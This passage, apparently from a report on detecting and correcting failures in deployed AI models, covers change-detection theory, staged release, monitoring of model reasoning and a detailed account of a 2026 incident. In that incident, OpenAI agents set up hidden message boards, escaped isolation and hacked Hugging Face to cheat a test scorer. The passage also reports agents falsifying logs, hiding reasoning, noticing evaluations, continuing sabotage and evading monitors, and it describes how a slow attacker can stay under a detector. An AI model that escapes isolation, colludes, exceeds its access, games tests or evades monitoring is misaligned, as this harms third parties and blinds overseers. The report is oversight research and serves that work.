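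About one time in twenty, the wait will by chance be more than three times the average. With the 1 percent sample, that means more than six days and 600 failures. The calculation assumes that the monitor has a 50 percent chance of recognizing each failure. A monitor with 50 percent recall may instead recognize all failures of one kind and none of another, in which case it will never catch the second kind, however long the developer waits.

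False alarms make real failures harder to find. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, or about 1,000 a day. By the time it catches the first real failure, after 29 minutes, it has also flagged about 20 harmless conversations, and somebody has to read all the flagged conversations to find the real failure. If the team doesn't have enough readers to do this, it has to watch the number of flags and decide when it has risen by more than chance would explain.

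### The theory of quickest change detection

Statisticians have studied that decision since the early days of factory quality control. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace this work to Walter Shewhart, who plotted measurements on a control chart and raised an alarm when one fell outside fixed limits. His method tests each measurement separately, so it is slow to detect a small but lasting change. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements, a method now called CUSUM (cumulative sum).

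CUSUM keeps a running score S that starts at zero. After each observation x, it adds the logarithm of how much more likely x would be after the change than before it, and it never lets the score fall below zero:

S_new = max(0, S_old + ln(p₁(x) / p₀(x)))

Here p₀(x) is the probability of x in normal operation and p₁(x) its probability after the change. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer delay.

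Gary Lorden, who did much of his early work on the problem with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, worked out how good any such method can be. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, looked for simple rules that come close to the best possible. In that theory, the user first sets γ (gamma), the average number of observations between false alarms when nothing has changed. The theory then asks how short the average delay can be in the worst case, and the answer for large γ is

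shortest delay ≈ ln γ / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new behavior from the old, the average evidence of the change that one observation supplies. If the new behavior looks almost like the old, D is close to zero and the delay is long. The numerator is how much evidence the detector needs before an alarm is credible. Lorden showed that CUSUM achieves this delay as false alarms become very rare, and George Moustakides later proved that no method does better by Lorden's criterion.

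For a monitor that either flags a conversation or doesn't, with a flag rate that goes from p₀ to p₁, the divergence is

D = p₁ ln(p₁ / p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))

Suppose the flag rate rises from 1 to 3 in 10,000 and we allow one false alarm per billion conversations. Then D is about 0.00013 and ln γ is 20.7, so the delay is about 160,000 conversations. At ten million conversations a day, that is 23 minutes, and false alarms come about once every hundred days.

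Each flag adds 1.1 to the running score, and each conversation without a flag subtracts 0.0002. In normal operation, about 10,000 conversations pass between flags and lower the score by 2.0. This is more than a flag adds, so the score keeps falling back to zero. After the change, only about 3,300 conversations pass between flags, so the score rises by a net 0.43 per flag and reaches 20.7 after about 48 flags.

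Lorden's formula is exact only in the limit. With these numbers, a finer approximation gives a perfectly tuned detector an average delay closer to 80,000 conversations, so 160,000 is right only to an order of magnitude. Two conclusions still hold. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 18,000 conversations to the delay, or less than three minutes. Small changes take much longer to detect. If the flag rate rises only from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the earlier rise, the formula gives a delay of 1.9 million conversations, about 12 times as many.

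Reading the flags therefore reveals failures sooner than only counting them. In the earlier illustration, the 50 real failures caught each day raise the number of daily flags from 1,000 to 1,050. By the finer approximation, even an ideal detector that used only the count would take about three days to detect the increase, whereas a person who read every flag would typically find a failure within half an hour.

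### Delay within a single answer

The same theory applies within a single answer. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) used it to study how soon a monitor can notice that a model has started making things up. Itkin measured the delay in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model writes one at a time, and allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens. The monitors' features carried about 3.5 units of evidence per token, so Lorden's formula gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. When the best monitors caught the start of a made-up passage, they took 11 to 13 tokens, but they caught fewer than a third of these starts. With the misses included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

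Most of the gap came from the detectors' scores, which used less than a quarter of the evidence in the features. The false alarms are a bigger practical problem. The answers in the test were about 120 tokens long, so a monitor that misfires once per 100 tokens would interrupt about half of honest answers or more. A usable monitor would need a much lower false-alarm rate, so it would miss even more.

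Developers may not notice such delays because the usual test scores don't measure them. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) examined a harmless failure that is convenient to study, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. They tested a rule that checked only whether an answer had reached the limit. It scored almost perfectly on the standard measure of how well a monitor separates good answers from bad, but it raised the alarm only after the model had reached the limit.

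De Negri and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and set the alarm threshold so that about 5 percent of healthy answers would trigger it. The typical first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began on two of the three models they tested, but after it began on the third, Mistral-7B-Instruct. A warning before the onset makes the detection delay negative, which is the best possible result for a reactive strategy, but so far this depends on the model and on a failure that gives advance signs.

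### Moving baselines and patient attackers

The classical theory assumes that observations are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known. Both assumptions are doubtful for a chatbot. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends change detection for deployed models but lists many ordinary reasons why the baseline may move, such as new users, different questions, model updates and new reference documents. OpenAI's forecasting study found that misbehavior rates did vary from week to week while the same model was in use. If p₀ drifts from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000 because students have returned from their holidays, a detector tuned to the old rate will raise false alarms much more often than planned.

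Continually updating the baseline can prevent false alarms, but it can also hide a slow decline. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested this on a simulated group of five AI agents that asked each other questions, some with answers that changed over time. A chart with fixed limits repeatedly raised alarms although the agents were only learning. A chart that took its limits from the previous 200 steps avoided these alarms. The researchers then made one agent start giving useless replies. The adaptive chart detected this when the change took ten steps. When the same change was spread over 800 steps, the limits shifted with it and the chart mostly raised no alarm, while the other agents' accuracy fell and stayed low.

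Helm and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that every monitor will either flag legitimate change or miss slow sabotage. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping some baselines fixed, for example by asking the same test questions every day. But it is hard to see how a monitor that looks only at behavior could distinguish gradual learning from gradual sabotage if the two look alike.

An attacker who understands the detector can exploit it even when the baseline is perfectly stable. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyzes an attacker who knows γ and uses it to choose how close to normal behavior to stay. The delay can then grow in proportion to γ rather than to its logarithm, so making false alarms ten times rarer can make the delay ten times as long.

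Suppose an attacker raises the flag rate by 1 percent, from 1 to 1.01 in 10,000. That adds ten flagged conversations a day, compared with 2,000 a day when the rate triples. But even a detector tuned to exactly this attack would need about 24 days to detect it, and by then the attacker would have caused about 240 extra flags. The tripled rate causes only about 30 before the alarm goes off. An attacker can therefore do more harm before being detected by going slowly, unless the harm has to happen all at once to be worth anything to them.

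### Oversight has to be faster than action

T is useful only when compared with the speed of the system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule. It applies methods from aviation and other dangerous industries to an imagined AI company whose coding agents work on the company's own software. One hazard it identifies is that the agents act faster than the people and programs overseeing them can detect a problem and step in.

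Their rule has three parts. For any action that matters to safety, detection and intervention must take less time than the system needs to act. If they take longer, the company must slow the system down or hold back its outputs until oversight catches up. If slow oversight has already led to harm, the company must stop the system, check everything it did in the meantime, repair the damage and remove the cause of the delay before restarting the system.

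As written, the rule compares a delay with a speed, which isn't quite possible. The sensible reading is that T must be shorter than the time between the decision to take a dangerous action and when its effects can no longer be stopped.

Public documents suggest that companies would struggle to meet this standard. Carlucci and colleagues cite a delay of about 30 minutes between the end of an interaction and human review, and note that both Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring agents after their sessions end. Some of these sessions last hours or a whole day. For example, if an agent takes one action every ten seconds and makes a dangerous mistake in the first minute of an eight-hour job, it will take about 3,000 more actions before anyone reviews the mistake. A colleague may also have added the agent's code to the company's software before the monitor reports a result.

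The decision can also take too long. In one of their scenarios, a safety team correctly sees that it should stop an agent, but approval takes so long that stopping it no longer helps. They also found that published safety documents name an executive who may widen a model's use before a full audit, but nobody who may narrow it. The companies may well have named someone internally. The analysis is based on public documents and a generic company, so it shows how oversight could fail but not how often it does. A response agreed in advance would shorten the decision, and Xie lists several that an alarm could trigger, such as switching to a fallback or suspending one feature.

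### Slowing the system down

A company that can't make T shorter can still give itself more time. The most direct way is a hold, a fixed wait between an action and its effect. If an agent orders payments at a steady rate and the bank sends each one only after a hold of H minutes, then

loss = rate × (T − H) if T is longer than H, and zero otherwise

If T is forty minutes, for example, and the company holds each payment for an hour, it can cancel every wrong payment. With a half-hour hold, it loses ten minutes' worth of them. Holding a monthly invoice does little harm, but a hold won't work for a program that has to answer a customer at once.

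A pause for approval goes further, because a person checks the action before it happens. Carlucci and colleagues imagine a company that requires approval for any command not on a list of permitted ones. This works as long as the list is right and the person actually checks each command. Carlucci and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people stop examining what a system does because it has usually been right. If an agent asks for permission 500 times a day, its supervisor will probably start approving requests without checking them.

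Rate limits restrict how many actions an agent can take in a given time. An agent that may send at most 30 emails an hour can send no more than 20 bad ones in forty minutes, whatever goes wrong. If harm spreads through those emails, the limit may also lengthen the doubling time d, which helps more than any one-off delay because T_max is proportional to d. However, rate limits only restrict the number of actions, and a single email with the wrong attachment may be enough to cause serious harm.

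### What staged release buys

Staged release limits how many people a fault can reach while the developer is still looking for it. In the earlier illustration, the model has ten million conversations a day and fails in one of every 100,000. If the developer can review 100,000 conversations a day, it can release the model to everyone and review 1 percent of the conversations, or release it to 1 percent of users and review all of their conversations.

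| | Everyone, 1% reviewed | 1% of users, all reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations reviewed per day | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Average wait for the first catch | 2 days | 2 days |
| Failures by then | about 200 | about 2 |
| Further failures if deciding and stopping take 6 hours | 25 | 0.25 |

A staged release needs the same review and the same wait as a full release, but it does a hundredth of the harm. Failures also continue at only one a day while people decide what to do and carry it out. Staged release is therefore the least resource-intensive way to gain time when harm is steady.

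Releasing to 1 percent of users first gives the developer less extra time to react when the harm keeps doubling. Starting with a hundredth of the harm gives log₂(100), or about 6.6, extra doubling times. That is almost a week if the harm doubles every day and 33 minutes if it doubles every five minutes. The developer gains even less time if the harm can spread from the first users to everybody else.

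The developer also has to decide how long each stage should last. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one failure, it needs to review about 3 / (r × q) conversations. For a failure rate r of one in 100,000 and a recall q of 50 percent, that means 600,000 conversations, or six days at the 1 percent stage. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would take 60 million conversations, or 600 days. No company will wait that long, so the developer will probably widen the release without having seen the failure, which will then occur about once a day.

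Some problems don't appear in a small release however long it lasts. Early users are often enthusiasts or employees, who may not ask what a lonely teenager or a professional criminal would ask. An attacker who has found a weakness has good reason to save it until the model is widely used. A few million agents that each sell shares at the first sign of trouble might move the market, though a few thousand wouldn't. Other problems are slow to develop. Growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, may take months to show, so a stage that lasts a week can miss it.

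## Detecting misbehavior while a model is running

Even when a first release is small, somebody has to notice when the model does something wrong. The makers of the office agent, which deletes old backups when a disk is almost full, could discover the fault from what the agent tells its users, its written reasoning, customers' complaints, security alerts or a later audit of the logs. Each source can show something the others don't, and some arrive much later.

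### What each signal can reveal

Outputs are the quickest to check. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories such as "harmless" and "helps make a weapon", can examine each reply before the user sees it. But it detects only the kinds of problems its developers trained it to detect, and it checks only the text. If the office agent reports that it has tidied the files, the classifier will let the message through, whatever the agent actually did to them.

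AISI tested several Claude models by having them take over work that already included sabotage, then compared their reasoning with what they told users. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, the two disagreed in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know what causes the difference. A monitor that read only what the model told users would have had little chance of detecting the sabotage in cases where that disagreed with the model's reasoning.

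A model's written reasoning can reveal a fault before it does damage. If the office agent writes that the disk is full and that it will remove the oldest backups, a monitor can stop it before it deletes any. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organizations, recommends the method but warns that it misses some misbehavior and may be fragile.

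The main weakness of monitoring a model's reasoning is that the model doesn't have to write down everything that influences it. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in the reasoning, and did not reliably admit it when asked. This matters most when the model's actions look innocent. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

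Customer complaints can reveal misbehavior without a monitor, but they can come very late. An office may not notice a deleted backup until its computer breaks down three months later. Users also complain mostly about harm to themselves. Someone who got a model's help with a fraud has no reason to report it to the company, and the victim may not know that a model was involved.

Security alerts come from the tools that companies already use to detect human intruders, which flag unusual logins, network scans and sudden surges in traffic. They don't depend on what the model writes, so they can still work when its reasoning is misleading. But an alert rarely identifies its cause, so somebody has to find out whether the traffic comes from an attacker, a broken program or ordinary heavy use. An agent that does harm with access its owner gave it may not set off an alert at all. The office agent,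 for example, has permission to delete files, so its deletions look normal unless somebody has set a limit on them.

An automated audit of stored conversations or logs, like the one that found calculator hacking, can reveal a pattern that seems harmless in any single case, such as a few missing backups in each of a hundred offices. Because the audit happens after the events it examines, it can limit further damage but not prevent the initial damage.

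Combining signals helps only if they fail in different cases. Two monitors that each catch half of all failures will together catch three quarters if their misses are independent, but still only half if they miss the same failures.

### Finding faults in users' reactions

Users often show that something is wrong without complaining. They repeat a question, become curt, or sound more and more discouraged. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these reactions to look for failures it had not thought to test for.

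The method begins with past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use them. Reasoning models, which Sheahan calls AI judges, look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. They then check whether something ChatGPT did might have caused this, quote the evidence and rate the severity from 0 to 7. Finally, they group similar cases so a person can read a list of recurring problems instead of millions of conversations.

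In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT did not ask what the user meant or suggest a backup, and it wrote code that deleted entire rows. The user ran it and lost all the data. A classifier might not have flagged the code, because the mistake became apparent only when the user reacted. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not work in the background, and the user waited for hours.

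Conversations in which the mood got worse were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Worsening mood is therefore a useful filter, but not a strong one. If the mood worsens in one conversation in ten and 1 percent of all conversations contain a violation, the violation rate is about 1.8 percent in the conversations that got worse and 0.9 percent in the rest. Judges who read only the conversations that got worse could find at most 18 percent of the violations, compared with about 10 percent if they read a random tenth of all conversations.

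OpenAI tested the judges on a set of real conversations and red-teaming examples with more bad behavior than normal use. GPT-5's severity ratings were closer to those of human experts than the older o3's were, and o3's were closer than o1's. The stronger judges also found more of the real problems while avoiding false alarms. Without being told what to look for, the judges found known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, including the complaint that GPT-5 was less warm.

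This is good evidence that the method can rediscover known problems. The evidence that it finds unknown ones is weaker, since Sheahan gives examples but doesn't say how many were new to OpenAI. Most of the examples broke existing rules.

The method can also miss harm to people outside the conversation. The judges caught ChatGPT polishing a message that asked somebody for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams, but only because the message was full of distress, which they took for the user's own. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch. The judges would probably have missed a scammer who wrote calmly.

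### AISI's tests of monitoring

Monitors that read a model's reasoning or actions don't rely on user complaints to detect misbehavior. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how monitorability was likely to change, and AISI warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode without intervention.

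Seven months later, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties monitors depend on were indeed weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on the same tests, that some were weakening "faster than we anticipated". A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

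Researchers tested which mathematics problems models could solve without writing out any working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier. Mathematics is only a stand-in for planning misbehavior. But deciding to delete a backup takes much less thought than a 40-minute problem, so a model like this could presumably make that decision without leaving a trace in its written reasoning.

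The researchers also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models omit things without being told to.

In a third experiment, models tried to leave a simulated isolated environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45 percent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The rate was 32 percent for a newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

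Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of the runs, so unnoticed escapes made up 45 percent of the attempts but only about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Its overall recall was not necessarily 55 percent, because some of the other attempts may have failed.

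Such a monitor may still catch a fault that recurs every day, but it protects much less well against an action a model needs to take only once.

Evaluation awareness also complicates monitoring. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them about a monitor. Telling a model about a monitor may deter misbehavior, but it may also leave the monitor less reasoning to read.

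凤凰网 notes that Google DeepMind described its model Argon as less monitorable than its predecessors and that OpenAI reported a marked decline in the monitorability of its model Astra's reasoning. Astra's agents also tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of OpenAI's internal work. But they were open about this in their reasoning, so a monitor that read it could have caught them.

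AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, an incident that shows how these signals work outside the laboratory. Users' reactions were not among the signals, because the agents were doing internal training tasks and tests and had no users.

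Hugging Face published its account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16, before anyone had identified the attacker. OpenAI published its own, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26, together with a technical report. On the same day, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published the findings of two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

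OpenAI ran the agents in isolated environments. They could fetch software from an internal store, but many of them were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another. On May 12, an agent left a note in the store asking other agents for a file it needed. Others found the note and left their own, and the store gradually became a message board. By May 26, some agents had gained internet access. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who later handled the incident did not know about the board.

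A second warning came on June 27, when a security tool detected unusual scanning inside OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and noticed that the agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before.

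They overloaded it, and it broke down late on July 4. The responders investigated on July 5 and found the unauthorized administrator access. They took the store offline, canceled the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had found and had a rebuilt store running early on July 6. This also wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Shortly after midnight on July 8, Greenwich time, agents were back on the internet, and later that day they had a new message board.

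METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They were looking for a way to cheat the test's automatic scorer and hoped that Hugging Face would have clues to how the scorer worked.

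On July 10, an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials left exposed on the web. Agents first extracted secret data from the company's servers early on July 11 and ran their own commands there that afternoon. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines. By July 13, they had run code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private collections of source code.

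Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it used language models to sort its security alerts, and several weak signals together pointed to a break-in. It cut off the intruding agents on Monday, July 13, about two days after the first theft of data. Its staff then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial models, but the safety filters blocked their requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff had to use an open-weights model on their own computers instead. The filters' mistake is an example of the weakness of classifiers described earlier, and it slowed the company's response.

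When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, it said it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On July 19, an OpenAI security tool reported unusual activity by accounts connected with the software store. The alert concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's network, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in there, and had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. OpenAI told Hugging Face what it had found and publicly disclosed its involvement on July 21.

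### Where the 68 days went

The dates and times in these reports give the following delays.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents, May 12 | Alert that exposed the agents, July 19 | 68 days |
| An OpenAI team sees signs, about May 26 | Same alert | 54 days |
| Earlier security alert, June 27 | Same alert | 22 days |
| Rebuilt store goes online, July 6 | Agents regain internet access, July 8 | 47 hours |
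| First data taken from Hugging Face, July 11 | OpenAI's alert, July 19 | 8 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, July 16 | OpenAI makes the connection, July 20 | 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert, July 19 | Responders begin stopping the tests | 5½ hours |

Apparently nobody noticed the signs of misbehavior for the first two weeks, even though the agents were very frank in their reasoning. One that discovered the message board wrote, "We've found other agents!" Another, about to attack Hugging Face, wrote that this was "arguably unauthorized." OpenAI had monitors that read such reasoning and used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests.

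OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, and at least nine days before the actual alert. This estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitors in its investigation. Still, the quoted reasoning makes it plausible that a monitor would have detected something.

Most of the delay, though, happened because people saw the signal and did not pass it on. Noticing the first message immediately would have saved at most 14 days. The other 54 days, almost four fifths of the total, passed after somebody at OpenAI had seen both the message board and the internet access. A second group recognized the message board on June 27, but the leaders who dealt with the outage a week later still did not know it existed.

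An agent leaving a note for another may have seemed merely odd, since OpenAI trains some agents to cooperate and it is not unusual for agents to cheat on tests. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. METR doesn't say when the researchers learned this. If they knew at the time, the information was more widely available inside the company than OpenAI's account suggests.

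The repair in early July failed because OpenAI made it before understanding the cause. The responders closed the weakness they had found, and it stayed closed. But OpenAI restarted the tests without changing the conditions that had caused the trouble. The agents still had impossible tasks, and they found other weaknesses. OpenAI later established that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from these 198. The research model had also been trained while the first message board existed, and rebuilding the store did not remove what the model had learned.

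A fourth weakness is slow response after an alert. On July 19, responders took five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the tests. During that time, agents gained control of another machine and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert. Even instant detection would not have prevented this, because the responders spent the time investigating and deciding what to do.

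The account of the missed signals comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR's agreement with the company covered only June 26 to July 13 and excluded the safeguards, the response and the planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that the company removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report says so. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long records. Using AI for this cost about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided.

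The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was examining. METR found no case in which it lied but couldn't rule this out. The same difficulty will arise in any automated audit that is too large for people to check.

### What OpenAI changed

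OpenAI stopped the tests on July 19 and 20 and then turned to the research model. By July 23, its staff reported that they had shut down every job using this family of models and secured the weights. Two days later, the company stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. But on July 29, nearly a week after the reported shutdown, it found and shut down one more version that was still in use.

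OpenAI quarantined the model instead of deleting it. The company moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. This preserved the evidence but made it hard to study, because METR could not question the model and, according to OpenAI, neither could the company's own researchers.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring of written reasoning, which it now requires for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is working on automatic shutdown for cases where nobody answers.

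These rules address the failures fairly directly. Wider monitoring should reveal signals that nobody saw before. OpenAI is writing down what behavior staff must report and to whom, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. This should make it harder for a warning to stay with one team or for tests to resume too soon. An alert and a decision within about an hour would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took most of a day to get from first stealing data to gaining broad control.

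The 30-minute rule may be the most valuable change because it reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, the staff on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, the staff would have had to show that it was false.

The company also paused part of its training of new models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model over hacking concerns, and reports that Anthropic and Meta had also seen agents leave their test environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute's response to its own incident with Mythos 5. The institute paused its riskiest tests and added real-time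 monitoring before resuming most of its work around the end of September.

All this monitoring depends on records that the agents cannot change. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that current models are still rather bad at hiding what they do, and that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in reasoning and logs. But he argues that developers should treat everything an agent writes as untrustworthy, and protect the systems that record and display it as carefully as any other security-critical system.

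The reports on the Hugging Face incident support him. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to falsify records of actions, but that none affected the logs its monitors read. METR, however, found false entries in about 7 percent of the records OpenAI gave it. The false entries were small experiments and easy to recognize, and METR found no sign that agents had used them to hide anything important, though it says it might have missed a more skillful forgery.

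Detection was much faster in a later case at OpenAI, which Rein cites. An agent reached a chatbot outside the company. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

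## Restricting, patching or withdrawing a released model

A developer who notices a fault in a released model can often take a milder step than switching it off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a range of measures for models that passed their tests despite being dangerous, and for models that become dangerous after release because people find ways to make them more capable.

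### From blocked accounts to full shutdown

The measures fall into five groups. The last column of the table applies them to the office agent that deletes backups.

| Measure | What the developer can do | For the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block certain accounts, or serve only approved ones | Serve only offices that keep separate backups |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts, actions or users | Allow five deletions an hour |
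| Restrict capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the model's memory, limit its autonomy | Ask a person before each deletion |
| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes uses, take away tools | Take away the delete command |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut its power or destroy it | Switch the agent off everywhere |

A developer can combine these measures. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly prompt limit, which makes it practical to run the model as an autonomous agent. Some people then use such agents to destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a few safety-critical customers, such as emergency services.

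The narrower measures do less damage to customers than a shutdown, but the developer has to know roughly what is wrong before using them. A shutdown works even if nobody understands the cause. The office company, for example, has no reason to remove the delete command until it knows that deletions are the problem.

O'Brien and colleagues also adapt a four-stage routine from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. During preparation, the developer decides what will trigger each measure, who may order it and what customers will use in the meantime. Monitoring, execution and recovery largely match the reactive cycle, but recovery also includes informing customers and testing the repaired model, preferably with outside help.

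Another of their scenarios shows how much depends on preparation. At one in the morning, a model starts giving answers unrelated to the questions. Customers rate more than 3 percent of the answers as unsatisfactory, and an automatic rule suspends the service for all but essential users. The strange answers continue, and by five o'clock the security team has concluded that somebody has broken in. The chief executive is asleep, but the team leader has the authority to shut the model down and does so. The team discovers only later that the model itself was diverting other users' requests to gain computing power.

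Developers now routinely block accounts, limit usage and filter outputs, but they have been slower to adopt rules for using these tools. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the advice to set thresholds in advance, but two years later Mengesha still found that developers had neglected response. Developers added some of the missing measures only after something had gone wrong. OpenAI introduced new rules after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a team to watch around the clock for reports of bypassed safeguards, shortly after such a report had forced the company to withdraw its best model.

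### Patching a filter from a few examples

A developer can patch a model to block one kind of misuse while leaving the model running. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied patches against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give harmful help despite its safeguards. No known defense stops every jailbreak, so the paper examined how well a developer could defend a model by learning quickly from the first few.

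Their best method has three steps.

1. The developer finds a successful jailbreak by checking conversations after they have taken place.
2. A language model writes about 1,000 imitations of it, each asking for some other kind of harmful help.
3. The developer trains a filter on the imitations, mixed with harmless requests, and sets its threshold so that it doesn't simply refuse more of everything. The filter then checks each new request before the model answers.

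The researchers tried this with six families of jailbreaks on GPT-4o and two small open models. Training the filter from one example of each family cut the success rate of new attempts of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions that the filter had not been trained on, the rate fell by a factor of more than 15. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests. Writing more imitations improved the filter a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

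These are early results on models that are now old, and the gap between a 240-fold and a 15-fold reduction matters in practice. Suppose a jailbreak used to work half the time. After a 240-fold reduction, it works about once in 480 attempts, but an altered version still works about once in 30. If each attempt has an independent chance, someone who tries the altered version 30 times has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore also needs to detect users who keep trying and block their accounts.

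The method works only if somebody detects the first successful attacks, and it can't take back the answers those attackers received. Peng and colleagues therefore warn that its value depends on the kind of misuse. A patch on the second day prevents most of the harm if a criminal needs a model's help for months, but if one answer is enough, it protects only against later criminals.

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in June 2026 gives some later evidence from a widely used product. The company trained a new filter against one reported jailbreak and found that it blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. That is in line with the laboratory result for familiar attacks, but the figure doesn't cover altered versions. The effect on ordinary users was also more noticeable, as the new filter stops more harmless requests during routine programming. This is probably because a programmer looking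 for security flaws to repair asks much the same questions as an attacker looking to exploit them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

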